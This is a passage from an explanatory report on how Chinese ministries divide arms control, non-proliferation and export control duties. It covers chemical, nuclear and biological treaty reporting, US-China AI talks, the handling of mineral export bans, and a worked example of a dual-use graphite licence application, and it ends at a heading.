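#### Chemical weapons

China's national office for the Chemical Weapons Convention has moved with the chemical industry's regulator through successive government reorganisations and has been at MIIT since 2008. Provincial offices work under it. Chemical companies report what they made, used and traded, and the national office compiles the results for the OPCW. For the treaty's Schedule 2 chemicals, which include thiodiglycol, a state must declare each year's activity within 90 days of the year's end and announce the coming year's plans at least 60 days before that year starts. A diplomatic ministry would struggle to meet these deadlines because it has no regular dealings with chemical plants.

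Inspections also depend on authority over companies. The OPCW may give as little as 48 hours' notice before inspecting a plant that handles the second group, and 120 hours for most other civilian plants. In that time, the national office has to alert the company and the local authorities, meet the inspectors and escort them to the site. It also has to make sure that managers open the right records while protecting trade secrets the treaty does not require them to reveal.

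China receives more inspections than any other country. By the end of 2024 it had received 701, including 508 at civilian industrial plants, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a November 2025 white paper from the State Council Information Office. The white paper also mentions an inter-ministerial joint meeting on carrying out the convention. Other departments have to take part because MIIT does not control some of the areas the treaty covers, such as military protection against chemical weapons.

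Diplomats also use the national office's work. In April 2023 China submitted a position paper on industry inspections to the treaty's review conference, arguing for a better structured and more efficient system. Diplomats present such papers in The Hague, where China's ambassador to the Netherlands also represents the country at the OPCW. Complaints about how inspectors choose plants presumably draw on MIIT's experience.

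The Ministry of Foreign Affairs has its own office for the large quantities of chemical weapons that Japanese forces left in China at the end of the Second World War, because progress in destroying them depends on negotiations with Tokyo. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges Japan to pay for the destruction. The two governments signed memorandums on this in 1999 and 2012, and the work has missed four deadlines. A foreign official asking about these weapons would deal with a different Chinese ministry than one asking about thiodiglycol production, although the same treaty covers both.

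#### Nuclear safeguards

As one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, China does not have to accept IAEA safeguards. It signed a voluntary agreement in 1988 under which it offers a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. An Additional Protocol to that agreement, in force since 2002, mainly requires China to report on its nuclear cooperation with states without nuclear weapons.

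CAEA runs both arrangements. It keeps the national accounts of nuclear material under safeguards, sends reports to Vienna and arranges inspectors' access with the companies that operate the plants. Its part in export control helps with the reporting, since much of what China must report under the protocol concerns transfers to other countries, which CAEA has already reviewed. MIIT also combines treaty implementation and export control for chemicals, so in both fields the body that reports to the international organisation knows what has been exported.

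CAEA has more of a diplomatic role than the chemical weapons office does. Its chairman usually leads the Chinese delegation to the IAEA's annual General Conference and deals directly with the agency's leadership. For many years the chairman has normally also headed SASTIND, the civilian agency that regulates the defence industry. Between conferences, China's permanent mission in Vienna, led by an ambassador from the MFA, represents the country on the IAEA's board.

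CAEA handles technical cooperation, nuclear security and safeguards in China, while the MFA handles disputes about other countries' nuclear programmes. The 2025 white paper, for example, criticises the plan by the United States and Britain to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and demands that IAEA members settle the safeguards question by consensus. Safeguards are a technical subject, but China's objection is political, and the MFA argues it both in the IAEA and at NPT meetings.

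The National Nuclear Safety Administration, not CAEA, handles China's reporting under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which concerns accidents at power plants. It is part of the Ministry of Ecology and Environment. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, but China operates monitoring stations for it. The treaty's preparatory organisation certified the most recent one, at Kunming, in August 2025. The white paper describes these stations but does not name the Chinese body that runs them.

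#### Biological weapons

The MFA does more of the work itself on biological weapons. The government's mechanism for carrying out the Biological Weapons Convention includes the MFA, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the departments responsible for defence, public security, agriculture and health. The MFA is the National Contact Point, according to China's State Council Information Office.

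The contact point's main routine task is to prepare the annual report that the convention's members have agreed to exchange as a confidence-building measure. The forms cover subjects including high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. The MFA handles none of these itself, so it has to collect the answers from the responsible departments and submit a single report. It coordinates and reports for treaty purposes but is not the lead department for biosecurity in general. The Biosecurity Law, which the legislature adopted on the same day in 2020 as the Export Control Law, provides for a wider national coordination mechanism in which the MFA is one of several members.

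MOFCOM licenses biological dual-use exports but is not among the seven named members of the treaty mechanism. The white paper's list ends with "other institutions", so MOFCOM may well attend. Its absence from the named members still fits the pattern, in which knowledge about laboratories and disease matters for the reports, while a separate procedure covers trade in equipment and pathogens.

A treaty change could alter this arrangement. China supports a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, and a dedicated international agency for biological arms control. If other states agreed, inspectors might visit Chinese laboratories and vaccine plants. The MFA would then need a partner that could open those sites at short notice, as MIIT does for chemical plants. The likely candidates would be the health commission and the agriculture ministry. For now, the nearest equivalent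 to an inspection is the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. China has nominated experts and laboratories to it and hosted laboratory exercises.

### Reporting to the Resolution 1540 committee

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the means to deliver them, away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Those laws must include export and border controls. States report to a committee of the Council, and China filed its first report in 2004.

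Resolution 1540 does not require a national authority, and states may instead name a point of contact for the committee. A complete answer from China would have to draw on Customs and all the departments that review exports, but the MFA is the ministry that visibly deals with the committee. *Remarks by Director General FU Cong at the Opening Session* (Fu, 2019) records that in 2019 the ministry's arms control director-general welcomed officials from across the region, on its behalf, to Xiamen, in southern China, for the third Asia-Pacific training course for the resolution's contact points. The MFA hosted the course with the committee and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, and China had co-hosted a fourth by November 2025.

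In its 2025 white paper, the government describes in general terms how it carries out the resolution. It mentions stronger domestic management and export control of sensitive materials and technologies, and efforts to stop non-state actors from acquiring them, but does not say which departments carry out which of the resolution's requirements. The 2021 white paper on export control is more useful to a foreign official who wants to know which ministry to ask about a given item.

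### The November 2025 white paper on export control and AI

The 2025 white paper covers arms control as a whole and has only a few paragraphs on export control. They present the 2020 law and the 2024 dual-use regulation as the basis of the system and describe enforcement that covers production, research, exports and financing. Financing matters because a bank or insurer may know about a deal that Customs never hears about. The paragraphs also mention information exchange between departments, teams of supporting experts, and compliance training for companies, research institutes and universities. They name no department, so they confirm the general policy but give little information about who does what.

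The paper also objects to other countries' use of export controls for "decoupling" and argues that developing countries have a right to technology for peaceful purposes. Chinese diplomats have taken this argument to the UN General Assembly, which adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions on peaceful uses in 2021, 2022 and 2024. The MFA campaigns against restrictive controls in New York while MOFCOM adds items and buyers to China's own lists. The government would answer that its controls serve non-proliferation or respond to other states' abuses, but the MFA has to defend each new MOFCOM measure to countries that have heard it argue for open trade.

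The white paper covers military uses of AI under a separate heading. It calls for human control of all relevant weapons systems and for an international framework with universal participation, preferably through the UN. China has submitted a position paper on military AI and takes part in the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The MFA's arms control diplomats are used to this kind of work, negotiating texts on military subjects in multilateral forums.

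The same passage commits China to "necessary measures to mitigate proliferation risks" from military AI, which could include export controls. It does not specify the measures or the department responsible, and it sets no limit on computing power or the release of models. It also opposes "sci-tech barriers" to peaceful AI. Eleven months later, MOFCOM and MOST proposed controls on AI technology exports. The two positions are compatible if the new controls stay narrow, but other governments will probably hold China to the earlier wording if the controls become broad.

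### Who has spoken for China on AI

The Chinese and American governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden had agreed to them the previous November. Yang Tao, director-general of the MFA's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese side. His department manages relations with the United States. The MFA's arms control department did not lead the delegation, although the talks concerned the risks of a technology with military uses. Officials from other Chinese departments also attended, including the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry.

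Different officials led the AI dialogue in September 2026, when the two countries' trade teams met in New York for their eighth round of consultations. AI was on the agenda, according to the headline of China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks for their governments, conducted the AI dialogue, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), which carries a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. He Lifeng ranks above any minister and oversees economic policy for the State Council.

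On 24 September, MOFCOM's spokesman announced the result of what he called the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, and placed the follow-up work under the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier.

During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two countries made the exchange a standing arrangement. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They later set the date for 27 November and prepared for the session within the trade mechanism, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Officials discussed the agenda and participants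 online and in person. As of 24 November, the session had not yet taken place. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposed that it turn to what developers must do before they release a system.

The shift from the MFA to economic officials may be at least partly a response to whom the United States sent, so it does not necessarily mean that the MFA has lost the subject. In 2024 the American side came from the White House and the State Department, and China sent a diplomat. In 2026 the United States put its treasury secretary in charge, and his usual Chinese counterpart is He Lifeng. If a later US administration returned the talks to the State Department, the Chinese lead might move back to the MFA.

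The agenda also affects who needs to attend. Bessent expected the November dialogue to cover methods of testing AI systems and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither subject is mainly diplomatic. An alert is useful only if the person who receives it can quickly reach a company or technical agency, and comparing test methods requires people who run tests. A vice premier can call on several ministries for this, while an MFA department can only ask them to cooperate. Trade officials also have an interest in the talks because chips and access to computing power are already part of the trade dispute.

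Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November brought military AI back into the discussion. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the meeting contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence"). The MFA's more cautious account mentioned preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control, but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report.

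The difference between the American and Chinese accounts matters because the Foreign Ministry's wording is the one Chinese departments can cite. Human control of weapons was already Chinese policy in the 2025 white paper, so the ministry's sentence committed the armed forces to nothing new. The Central Military Commission, rather than the industry or commerce ministry, would have to carry out any firmer promise because it is responsible for military operations.

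## How the departments are coordinated and who decides disputes

Because the Equipment Development Department answers to the CMC and the other departments answer to the State Council, a higher authority must settle some disagreements over export control. Chinese law provides for a standing body to coordinate the departments. It also reserves some decisions for the State Council, or for the State Council and the CMC jointly.

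The 2020 Export Control Law created a standing **coordination mechanism** to settle major matters across departments. Article 5 gives it one task, coordinating "major issues", according to the bilingual text in China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China* (2020). For dual-use items, Article 4 of the State Council's 2024 regulation adds that the mechanism organises and guides the work. MOFCOM remains responsible for that work, so the regulation places the mechanism above MOFCOM on policy but leaves licensing with the ministry. Neither text defines which matters are major.

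The coordination mechanism is separate from joint review, which covers a single application, and from the formal approvals that only the State Council and the Central Military Commission can give.

| | Joint review | Coordination mechanism | Higher approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One export application | Major matters involving several departments | Decisions the law reserves for the top |
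| Participants | The lead department and others with relevant duties | No published list | The State Council, or the State Council and the CMC |
| Result | The lead department grants or refuses a licence | Guidance and joint campaigns | Approval or refusal |
| Public trace | Usually none | Notices of some meetings | Sometimes a phrase in an announcement |

Neither text gives the mechanism power to grant a licence, overrule MOFCOM or approve a ban, or specifies whether its conclusions bind the departments. MOFCOM would still find it hard to ignore a body that a State Council regulation assigns to guide it. The law also provides for a purely advisory panel of experts.

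### What the government has published about the mechanism

Neither the law nor the regulation names the mechanism's members or chair, mentions an office, or explains how the members reach decisions.

No charter for the export control mechanism appears to be public, although the government does publish charters for some other bodies. In March 2016, for example, the State Council released its reply to MOFCOM approving a joint conference of ministries on trade facilitation. That document puts a State Council leader in charge, sets out the conference's functions, names its 16 member departments, and bars the conference from having its own seal or issuing formal documents.

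Most of what outsiders know about this coordination comes from reports of meetings in 2025. *The Office of the National Export Control Coordination Mechanism has deployed* (2025), a metals trade site's English version of a MOFCOM notice, confirms that the mechanism has an office. On 9 May 2025 the office convened MOFCOM, the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of State Security, Customs, the Supreme People's Court, the Supreme People's Procuratorate (the national prosecution service), the State Post Bureau and other departments to launch a campaign against the smuggling of strategic minerals. Export Compliance Daily's *China Planning Enforcement Campaign for Illegal Exports of Critical Minerals* (2025) reports that MOFCOM accused "overseas entities" of colluding with people in China to evade the controls.

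Three days later the office called a broader meeting. *Meeting on Strengthening the Deployment of Full-Chain Management and Control* (2025), from the same trade site, lists MIIT, the natural resources and transport ministries and the commission that supervises state-owned companies among the participants. Officials there called on departments and local authorities to track mineral flows, share information and set up early warnings, as Wang (2025) reported in *Nation strengthens control to stop illegal outflow of strategic minerals*. More than a dozen central and provincial agencies took part in the campaign, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Trade Talks, Real Moves*. In July the office met again with the same seven named bodies as on 9 May, according to 莊, a journalist at a Taiwanese financial news site who cited a Bloomberg report.

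The bodies that attended are not necessarily members. Article 5 covers departments of the State Council and the CMC. The courts and the procuratorate belong to neither, so the office probably invited them because smuggling cases lead to prosecutions. MOFCOM published the two May notices and is listed first in both, which suggests that the office sits inside the ministry, but neither the law nor the regulation places it there. The Foreign Ministry, CAEA and SASTIND are not among the seven bodies listed, but they may have been among the unnamed "other departments".

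Both May notices present the meetings as carrying out decisions of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, so in these two cases, at least, the office was organising work that the leadership had already ordered. Neither meeting dealt publicly with a dispute between departments over a policy or a licence.

The 2021 white paper describes a six-member consultation mechanism for dual-use items, which may or may not be part of the national mechanism. The consultation mechanism's task is closer to joint review, and its members are the departments with technical or diplomatic knowledge of the goods. They do not include the police and prosecutors, who were prominent in 2025.

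### Decisions that go above the departments

The 2020 law and the 2024 regulation require approval from above for five kinds of decision:

- **Major policies.** The lead department prepares them with other departments and submits them for approval.
- **Temporary controls** on goods, technologies or services that are not on a control list.
- **Bans** on exporting an item at all, or on exporting it to a particular country, region, organisation or person.
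- **Single dual-use exports with a significant impact** on national security and interests. MOFCOM reports these cases with the relevant departments, and its usual limit of 45 working days no longer applies.
- **Major arms exports**, which always need both the State Council and the CMC.

For the first four, the texts require approval from the State Council, or from the State Council and the CMC, but they don't specify when the CMC has to join. A ban that affected Chinese weapons production would be an obvious case for including it.

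When both must approve, either could block the decision by refusing. The law has no procedure for resolving a deadlock, which would presumably be settled by Xi Jinping, as head of both the CMC and the Party, or by a Party body under him.

MOFCOM has considerable influence over which dual-use cases go to higher authorities, because it receives the applications and the regulation does not define a "significant impact". A department that is overruled in a joint review has no published right of appeal, but it can complain to its superiors in the State Council or the CMC.

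The law also offers two ways to cut off a foreign buyer. Article 10 requires higher approval for a ban on exports to a specific organisation. Article 18 lets the export control authorities put an importer or end user on the restricted name list and prohibit trade in controlled items with it, without requiring them to ask the State Council. MOFCOM can therefore probably block a single company on its own authority, whereas a ban on exports to a whole country needs higher approval.

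The State Council also approves some decisions that the law does not expressly assign to it. The law requires only "prescribed procedures" for revising a control list, but the State Council approved the single dual-use list of November 2024, according to MOFCOM's published questions and answers.

### Two accounts of how disagreements end

*Building a Coordinated and Efficient Export Control Regime*, the chapter on institutions in the government's white paper, published by China Daily, describes a "sound working mechanism" and clearly assigned roles. The claim about roles is largely fair, since the rules name a lead department for most goods. But the white paper gives no example of a dispute, and it was written to present the system favorably to foreign readers.

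Outside studies describe a less orderly process. In his 2005 book, Medeiros found that China had an extensive interagency system for vetting sensitive exports, and that senior offices in the State Council and the CMC could step in on controversial ones. He thought the system was young and short of money and trained staff. MOFCOM had no computerised database of past licences, so officials reviewing a sale could not easily check earlier decisions about the same buyer.

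Chinese officials told the U.S. Embassy in Beijing that the State Council would settle disputes that the reviewing agencies could not resolve, according to a leaked embassy cable, *China's Export Controls* (2007). Special groups reportedly existed for this purpose, but the embassy found little evidence that they met regularly. A private mirror of the WikiLeaks collection reproduces the cable under the number 07BEIJING120.

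The cable also gives some idea of how the departments influenced one another below that level:

- The Foreign Ministry chaired a task force that passed on foreign embassies' warnings about suspicious exports. The embassy thought the ministry could be particularly influential when it saw China's interests at stake, because it was the first to hear foreign criticism.
- The NDRC, the planning ministry, sometimes acted as a broker. A Chinese official described China's response to a proposed US rule on exports to China as a compromise that the NDRC had drafted.
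- COSTIND, SASTIND's predecessor, consulted MOFCOM and the Foreign Ministry on arms exports only case by case. A Chinese expert claimed that it received a percentage of the sales it approved, which the embassy could not confirm.

A rapid-reaction task force was supposed to settle disputes between agencies over who should investigate a violation. The embassy believed that its members included MOFCOM, the Foreign Ministry, Customs, COSTIND, the NDRC, the defence ministry, the police and state security. Four of these eight (MOFCOM, Customs, the police and state security) attended the May 2025 meeting on smuggling, so the mechanism's office may have taken over some of the task force's work. One of the embassy's Chinese contacts thought coordination was improving, while another thought it was still lacking.

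In a 2012 study, Huang called the decision-making structure "complex and often opaque" and reported growing disputes over arms deals, but did not count them. The only example Huang named, the cancelled shipment to Zimbabwe, may not be typical of cases that stayed out of the newspapers.

The three sources agree, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be. The cable lists Medeiros' book among its sources, alongside conversations with Chinese officials and scholars. Huang's passage on enforcement repeats several sentences from the book's summary almost word for word. The cable's conversations with officials and scholars are its most valuable part, though the officials had reasons to present their ministries favourably to a foreign embassy.

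All three accounts are also old. The government has since reorganised several of the bodies they describe, and Chinese law had no national coordination mechanism when they were written. The embassy's doubt about whether senior groups met regularly does not apply to the mechanism's office, which held at least three meetings between May and July 2025. On licensing disputes, though, no more recent account replaces these three. The official and outside versions could both be partly right, with the rules settling which department leads and officials negotiating in private over how much the other departments' objections count.

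### The ban on minerals for the United States

A recent restriction, part of which China has twice suspended, shows more of the process. On 3 December 2024 MOFCOM issued Announcement No. 46. Its first clause banned dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes. Under the second, MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and would examine the end users and end uses of graphite more strictly. Chips and defence systems use several of these materials.

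The announcement took effect at once. It also made people in any country liable if they passed the Chinese-made goods to American buyers, and CISTEC pointed out the same day that this covered shipments from third countries. MOFCOM gave national security, national interests and international obligations such as non-proliferation as its reasons.

The timing suggested another motive, since the United States had announced new limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 2 December, according to *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), translated by CSET, an American research centre. Both clauses restricted exports to a particular country or its forces. The law normally requires the State Council to approve such restrictions, so officials had probably prepared the announcement before the American decision.

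Xi and Trump met in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025 and reached an understanding on trade. On 9 November MOFCOM suspended the second clause until 27 November 2026 in its *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025). The one-sentence decision gives no reason. On 23 November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 in another one-sentence notice.

Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the first clause stayed in force throughout. American companies that buy the minerals for civilian use still depend on MOFCOM, because each export needs a licence. The suspension only returns their suppliers' applications to the ordinary review, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月 鎵、鍺、銻及石墨等兩用物項至明年1月27日* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said in VOA's *China extends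 suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had extended a pause in restrictions specific to the United States and kept its general licensing system.

### The rare earth controls of October 2025

MOFCOM had announced a larger set of controls on 9 October 2025, some of them jointly with Customs. UDN's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026) summarises the six announcements:

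- No. 55 covered synthetic diamond and related goods.
- No. 56 covered equipment and materials for processing rare earths, a group of metals with uses that include strong magnets.
- No. 57 covered five rare earth elements: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium.
- No. 58 covered lithium batteries, their electrode materials, and the equipment and technology for making them.
- No. 61 required foreign organisations to get a Chinese licence before shipping specified goods from one foreign country to another.
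- No. 62 covered technology for mining and separating rare earths and making magnets, and barred Chinese citizens from helping such projects abroad without a licence.

None of the six announcements is now in force. MOFCOM and Customs suspended them on 7 November 2025, in MOFCOM's *公布暂停实施商务部、海关总署公告2025年第55号、56号、57号、58号及商务部公告2025年第61号、62号的决定* (2025). The suspension followed trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, according to Tin Tức's *Trung Quốc* (2026), a Vietnamese report drawing on Xinhua. It was due to end on 10 November 2026, but the two bodies extended it to 10 January 2027.

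The notices do not mention the controls that China imposed on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, so these still apply, which helps explain why the suspensions have not ended the dispute over supplies. On 6 November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained to Vice Premier He Lifeng that China was not fully meeting its Busan commitments on rare earths. UDN's report on the mineral extension also cites, second-hand, a think tank's estimate that Chinese rare earth exports to the United States had fallen by 75 per cent in the year after Busan. MOFCOM can still approve licences slowly under the suspension, so a fall of any size is possible.

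Unless MOFCOM acts again, the suspended controls in the October announcements will return on 11 January 2027, and those in the second clause of the 2024 announcement will return on 28 January. The wider trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January.

### Who evidently decided

MOFCOM alone signed the 2024 restriction and its two suspensions, but both suspensions begin with the words "upon approval" (经批准), and MOFCOM did not identify the approver. The State Council is the most likely approver, with or without the CMC, because only they can approve a ban on exports to a country. MOFCOM named the State Council when it published the control list in November 2024, so the vaguer wording in the suspensions may be deliberate, or just a drafting habit.

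The events of 9 November 2026 are stronger evidence of a decision above the ministry. Several government bodies extended their concessions to the United States that day, and most of the extensions had the same length:

| Measure | Who announced the extension | Length of the extension | Approval or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 export controls | MOFCOM and Customs | To 10 January 2027 | "Upon approval" |
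| Dual-use export ban on 16 US entities | MOFCOM | Two months | Latest round of trade talks |
| Extra 24 per cent tariff on US goods | State Council's tariff commission | Two months | State Council approval, after the presidents' Washington meeting |
| Special port fees on US ships | Ministry of Transport | To 10 January 2027 | None reported |

The tariff commission's notice is the only one that names both the approving body and the political agreement behind it. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports a MOFCOM spokesperson as saying that the ministry was carrying out the consensus of the eighth round of trade talks. The United States had made matching extensions on tariff exemptions and port fees three days earlier. MOFCOM could not have arranged a package of tariffs, shipping fees and export controls by itself. He Lifeng's negotiating team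 probably settled the terms, within limits that the two presidents had agreed. The two-month extension of the mineral suspension on 24 November fits this pattern.

The Foreign Ministry, CAEA, SASTIND and the Equipment Development Department, which are the non-proliferation bodies, signed none of the notices in this sequence. MOFCOM publishes other departments' signatures when they issue a measure jointly, as the Equipment Development Department did for the drone controls of October 2026. These bodies may have given their views in private, since Article 13 of the regulation requires MOFCOM to work with relevant departments on bans. The coordination mechanism has no visible role in the decisions either, although its office later ran the campaign to stop smugglers evading the restrictions.

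MOFCOM gave non-proliferation as one of its reasons for the 2024 announcement, but that reason does not fit the second clause well. If selling germanium to civilian American buyers was a proliferation risk in December 2024, the ministry has never explained why the risk had eased by November 2025 or why it might return on a fixed date in January 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade policy academy, told Global Times that the extension showed goodwill within the existing consultations and that the controls serve national security. The government could reply that the law protects national interests as well as preventing proliferation, and that trade leverage is one such interest. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it makes the second clause a tool of trade policy. The first clause, which concerns American military users, has a clearer security purpose, and the negotiators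 have not changed it.

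## How a dual-use export licence is decided

MOFCOM needed higher approval to suspend the controls on mineral exports to the United States, but it decides most ordinary licence applications without referring them to the State Council. In a hypothetical case, a company in Hunan province has agreed to sell eight tonnes of graphite blocks to a factory in Malaysia, which will cut them into moulds for casting metal.

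### Classifying the goods

The Hunan company must first check whether its graphite is on the dual-use list. Artificial graphite is listed only if its purity exceeds 99.9 per cent, its flexural strength exceeds 30 megapascals and its density exceeds 1.73 grams per cubic centimetre. MOFCOM explains this in its March 2025 guide for applicants, which CISTEC has published in Japanese. Graphite this dense and pure can slow neutrons in some nuclear reactors and survive the heat in a rocket nozzle.

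If the Hunan blocks are 99.95 per cent pure, with a strength of 45 megapascals and a density of 1.80, they need a licence. A cheaper grade with a density of 1.70 would not be on the list, even if the company sold it under the same name.

The control list groups items into ten industry fields, each divided into five types. An item's code begins with a number for its field and a letter for its type. The graphite is 1C108, gallium materials are 3C001, and the rare earth technology that MOFCOM listed in October 2025 is 1E902. MOFCOM runs a searchable version online.

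The Han Kun lawyers Jiang, Xiong and Shi say that relying on technical figures instead of customs codes puts more of the burden on companies, because a customs clerk who knows the codes may not know the product's composition or performance.

If the company still cannot tell, it can ask MOFCOM online, giving the product's performance figures, its main uses and the reason for the doubt. The reply is valid for six months but is not a licence. According to Jiang, Xiong and Shi, a company can use it as an important reference when it exports or applies for one.

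### The documents and the end-user certificate

Only the Chinese exporter can apply, not the Malaysian factory, as Canada's Trade Commissioner Service warns foreign buyers in *Navigating China's export control license application*. MOFCOM charges no fee, and in 2025 it stopped requiring dual-use exporters to register before they apply.

The Hunan company has to submit:

- an application form with the company seal and the handwritten signature of its legal representative;
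- identity documents for the legal representative, the main manager and the person handling the export;
- a copy of the contract;
- a technical description or test report with the measured purity, strength and density;
- a certificate of the end user and end use, with a Chinese translation;
- profiles of the importer and the end user.

The Malaysian factory provides the certificate. A responsible person there signs the original by hand, and the Hunan company puts its seal on the translation to confirm its accuracy. In the certificate, the factory makes the required promises about resale and changes of use and describes what it will do with the graphite. "Industrial use" would be too vague, but MOFCOM gives the manufacture of refractory bricks, which line furnaces, as an example of an acceptable description.

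For riskier exports, MOFCOM can ask for a certificate that the buyer's government has issued or verified, which gives that government a small part in some Chinese licensing decisions. China Daily's text of the 2021 white paper adds verification by the Chinese embassy or consulate in the buyer's country. Canada's trade service offers to help companies that need a certificate.

MOFCOM may also ask why the factory needs eight tonnes. The Hunan company can answer with records of earlier sales, the factory's production capacity or its customers' demand. A factory that orders far more graphite than it can use may be buying for someone else. If the sale went through a trading company in Singapore, the Hunan company would have to explain the trading company's role or supply the contracts for both legs of the sale.

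Many of the common errors that MOFCOM lists in the guide are mismatches, such as a contract number on the form that differs from the one on the contract, or Chinese and English descriptions of the end use that do not agree. Small mistakes like these can delay a licence by weeks, because the time limit does not start until the file is complete.

### From the province to the ministry

The company files online and sends the signed application and the original certificate on paper to Hunan's commerce department. The department checks that the application meets the basic requirements and forwards it to MOFCOM. Companies owned by the central government also apply through the commerce department of the province where they are based.

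The provincial department can return a poor file but does not decide whether the graphite may leave China. The 2024 regulation sets no deadline for this stage. According to the white paper, paperless processing, which MOFCOM introduced in July 2021, shortened the whole procedure by five to seven days.

### What the departments look for

Once MOFCOM accepts the file, it can consult the other five members of the review mechanism described in the white paper. For the graphite, CAEA would have the expertise to judge whether the blocks could serve in a reactor. SASTIND and the Equipment Development Department would recognise a missile use, and the Foreign Ministry could comment on the risk of re-export from Malaysia.

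Applicants can follow a file's progress online, where one stage is called countersigning. MOFCOM tells them that a department usually countersigns within ten working days. If all five departments did this one after another, they could take 50 working days, more than the legal limit for the whole review. The departments must therefore work at the same time, or MOFCOM must consult fewer of them in most cases.

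MOFCOM can also seek advice from outside experts. An expert could check, for instance, whether a factory that makes casting moulds needs such a dense grade of graphite. Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and MOFCOM can remove any who seriously breach professional ethics.

According to the white paper, the departments weigh national security and interests, China's international obligations, the end user and the end use. These criteria leave room for judgement, so two departments could assess the same application differently. MOFCOM then grants the licence or refuses it in writing.

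### Counting the 45 working days

Article 17 of the State Council's 2024 regulation gives MOFCOM 45 working days to decide from the date it accepts the application, which is nine weeks if there are no public holidays in between. If MOFCOM accepted the graphite file on Monday 22 June 2026, and the count began the next day, the deadline would be Monday 24 August.

Time spent on technical identification of the goods, expert opinions, and on-site checks of the exporter or the end user does not count toward the deadline for a decision. If MOFCOM spends five working days waiting for an expert and ten more visiting the Malaysian factory, the deadline moves back by fifteen working days.

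| Event | Date in 2026 | Working days used |
|---|---|---|
| MOFCOM accepts the complete file | 22 June | 0 |
| MOFCOM asks an expert; the clock stops | 6 July | 10 |
| The expert replies; the clock restarts | 13 July | 10 |
| The factory check begins; the clock stops | 27 July | 20 |
| The check ends; the clock restarts | 10 August | 20 |
| Last day for a decision | 14 September | 45 |

The review now takes up to 12 weeks instead of nine, and MOFCOM has kept within its limit. The regulation doesn't limit how long a check can take, so a slow one could add months.

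The limit does not apply when MOFCOM has to refer a sale upwards because of its impact on national security and interests, or when the buyer is on MOFCOM's watch list. Silence does not count as approval under the regulation, so a company that has heard nothing after 45 working days still cannot ship.

### Issuing and using the licence

MOFCOM's approval and the licence are separate documents. MOFCOM's approval form has one box for the seal of the department that approved the export and another for the issuing body. The Hunan company uses the electronic approval to collect its licence from the provincial commerce department's system.

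A licence normally covers one shipment, but one application can produce up to 12 licences. The Hunan company plans to send four lots of two tonnes, so it asks for four licences in one application. All the goods must have the same specification. For bulk or unpackaged goods, the exporter may ship up to 5 per cent more than the licensed amount.

The company can ask to change minor details while the licence is valid, such as the port or the means of transport, but it must stop using the licence while MOFCOM considers the request, which can take up to 20 working days. A new end user, end use or destination requires a fresh application. MOFCOM can suspend a licence if the circumstances behind it change significantly, and withdraw it if it finds a serious risk.

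After shipping, the company must report the delivery and how the goods are actually used, and keep its records for at least five years. If it learns that the factory might resell the graphite, it has to stop exporting and inform MOFCOM.

#### The draft revision of the licence measures

MOFCOM does not appear to have adopted its September 2025 draft of new licence measures. Until it does, exporters should treat the draft as a sign of what MOFCOM wants.

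Much of MOFCOM's draft would confirm current practice. It keeps the rule of one licence per shipment and the maximum of 12 lots. An exporter would have to request an extension at least 20 working days before the licence expired and could get only one extension. The draft also names MOFCOM's quota and licence bureau and 37 provincial and city commerce departments as the bodies that may issue licences.

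A more serious change for exporters is that MOFCOM would treat a shipment as an export without a licence if the actual goods, destination, end user or end use differed from those on the licence. CISTEC describes this as a new provision. A Hunan company that sent its graphite to a different factory in Malaysia could face the same penalties as one that had never applied for a licence.

### Three forms of permission

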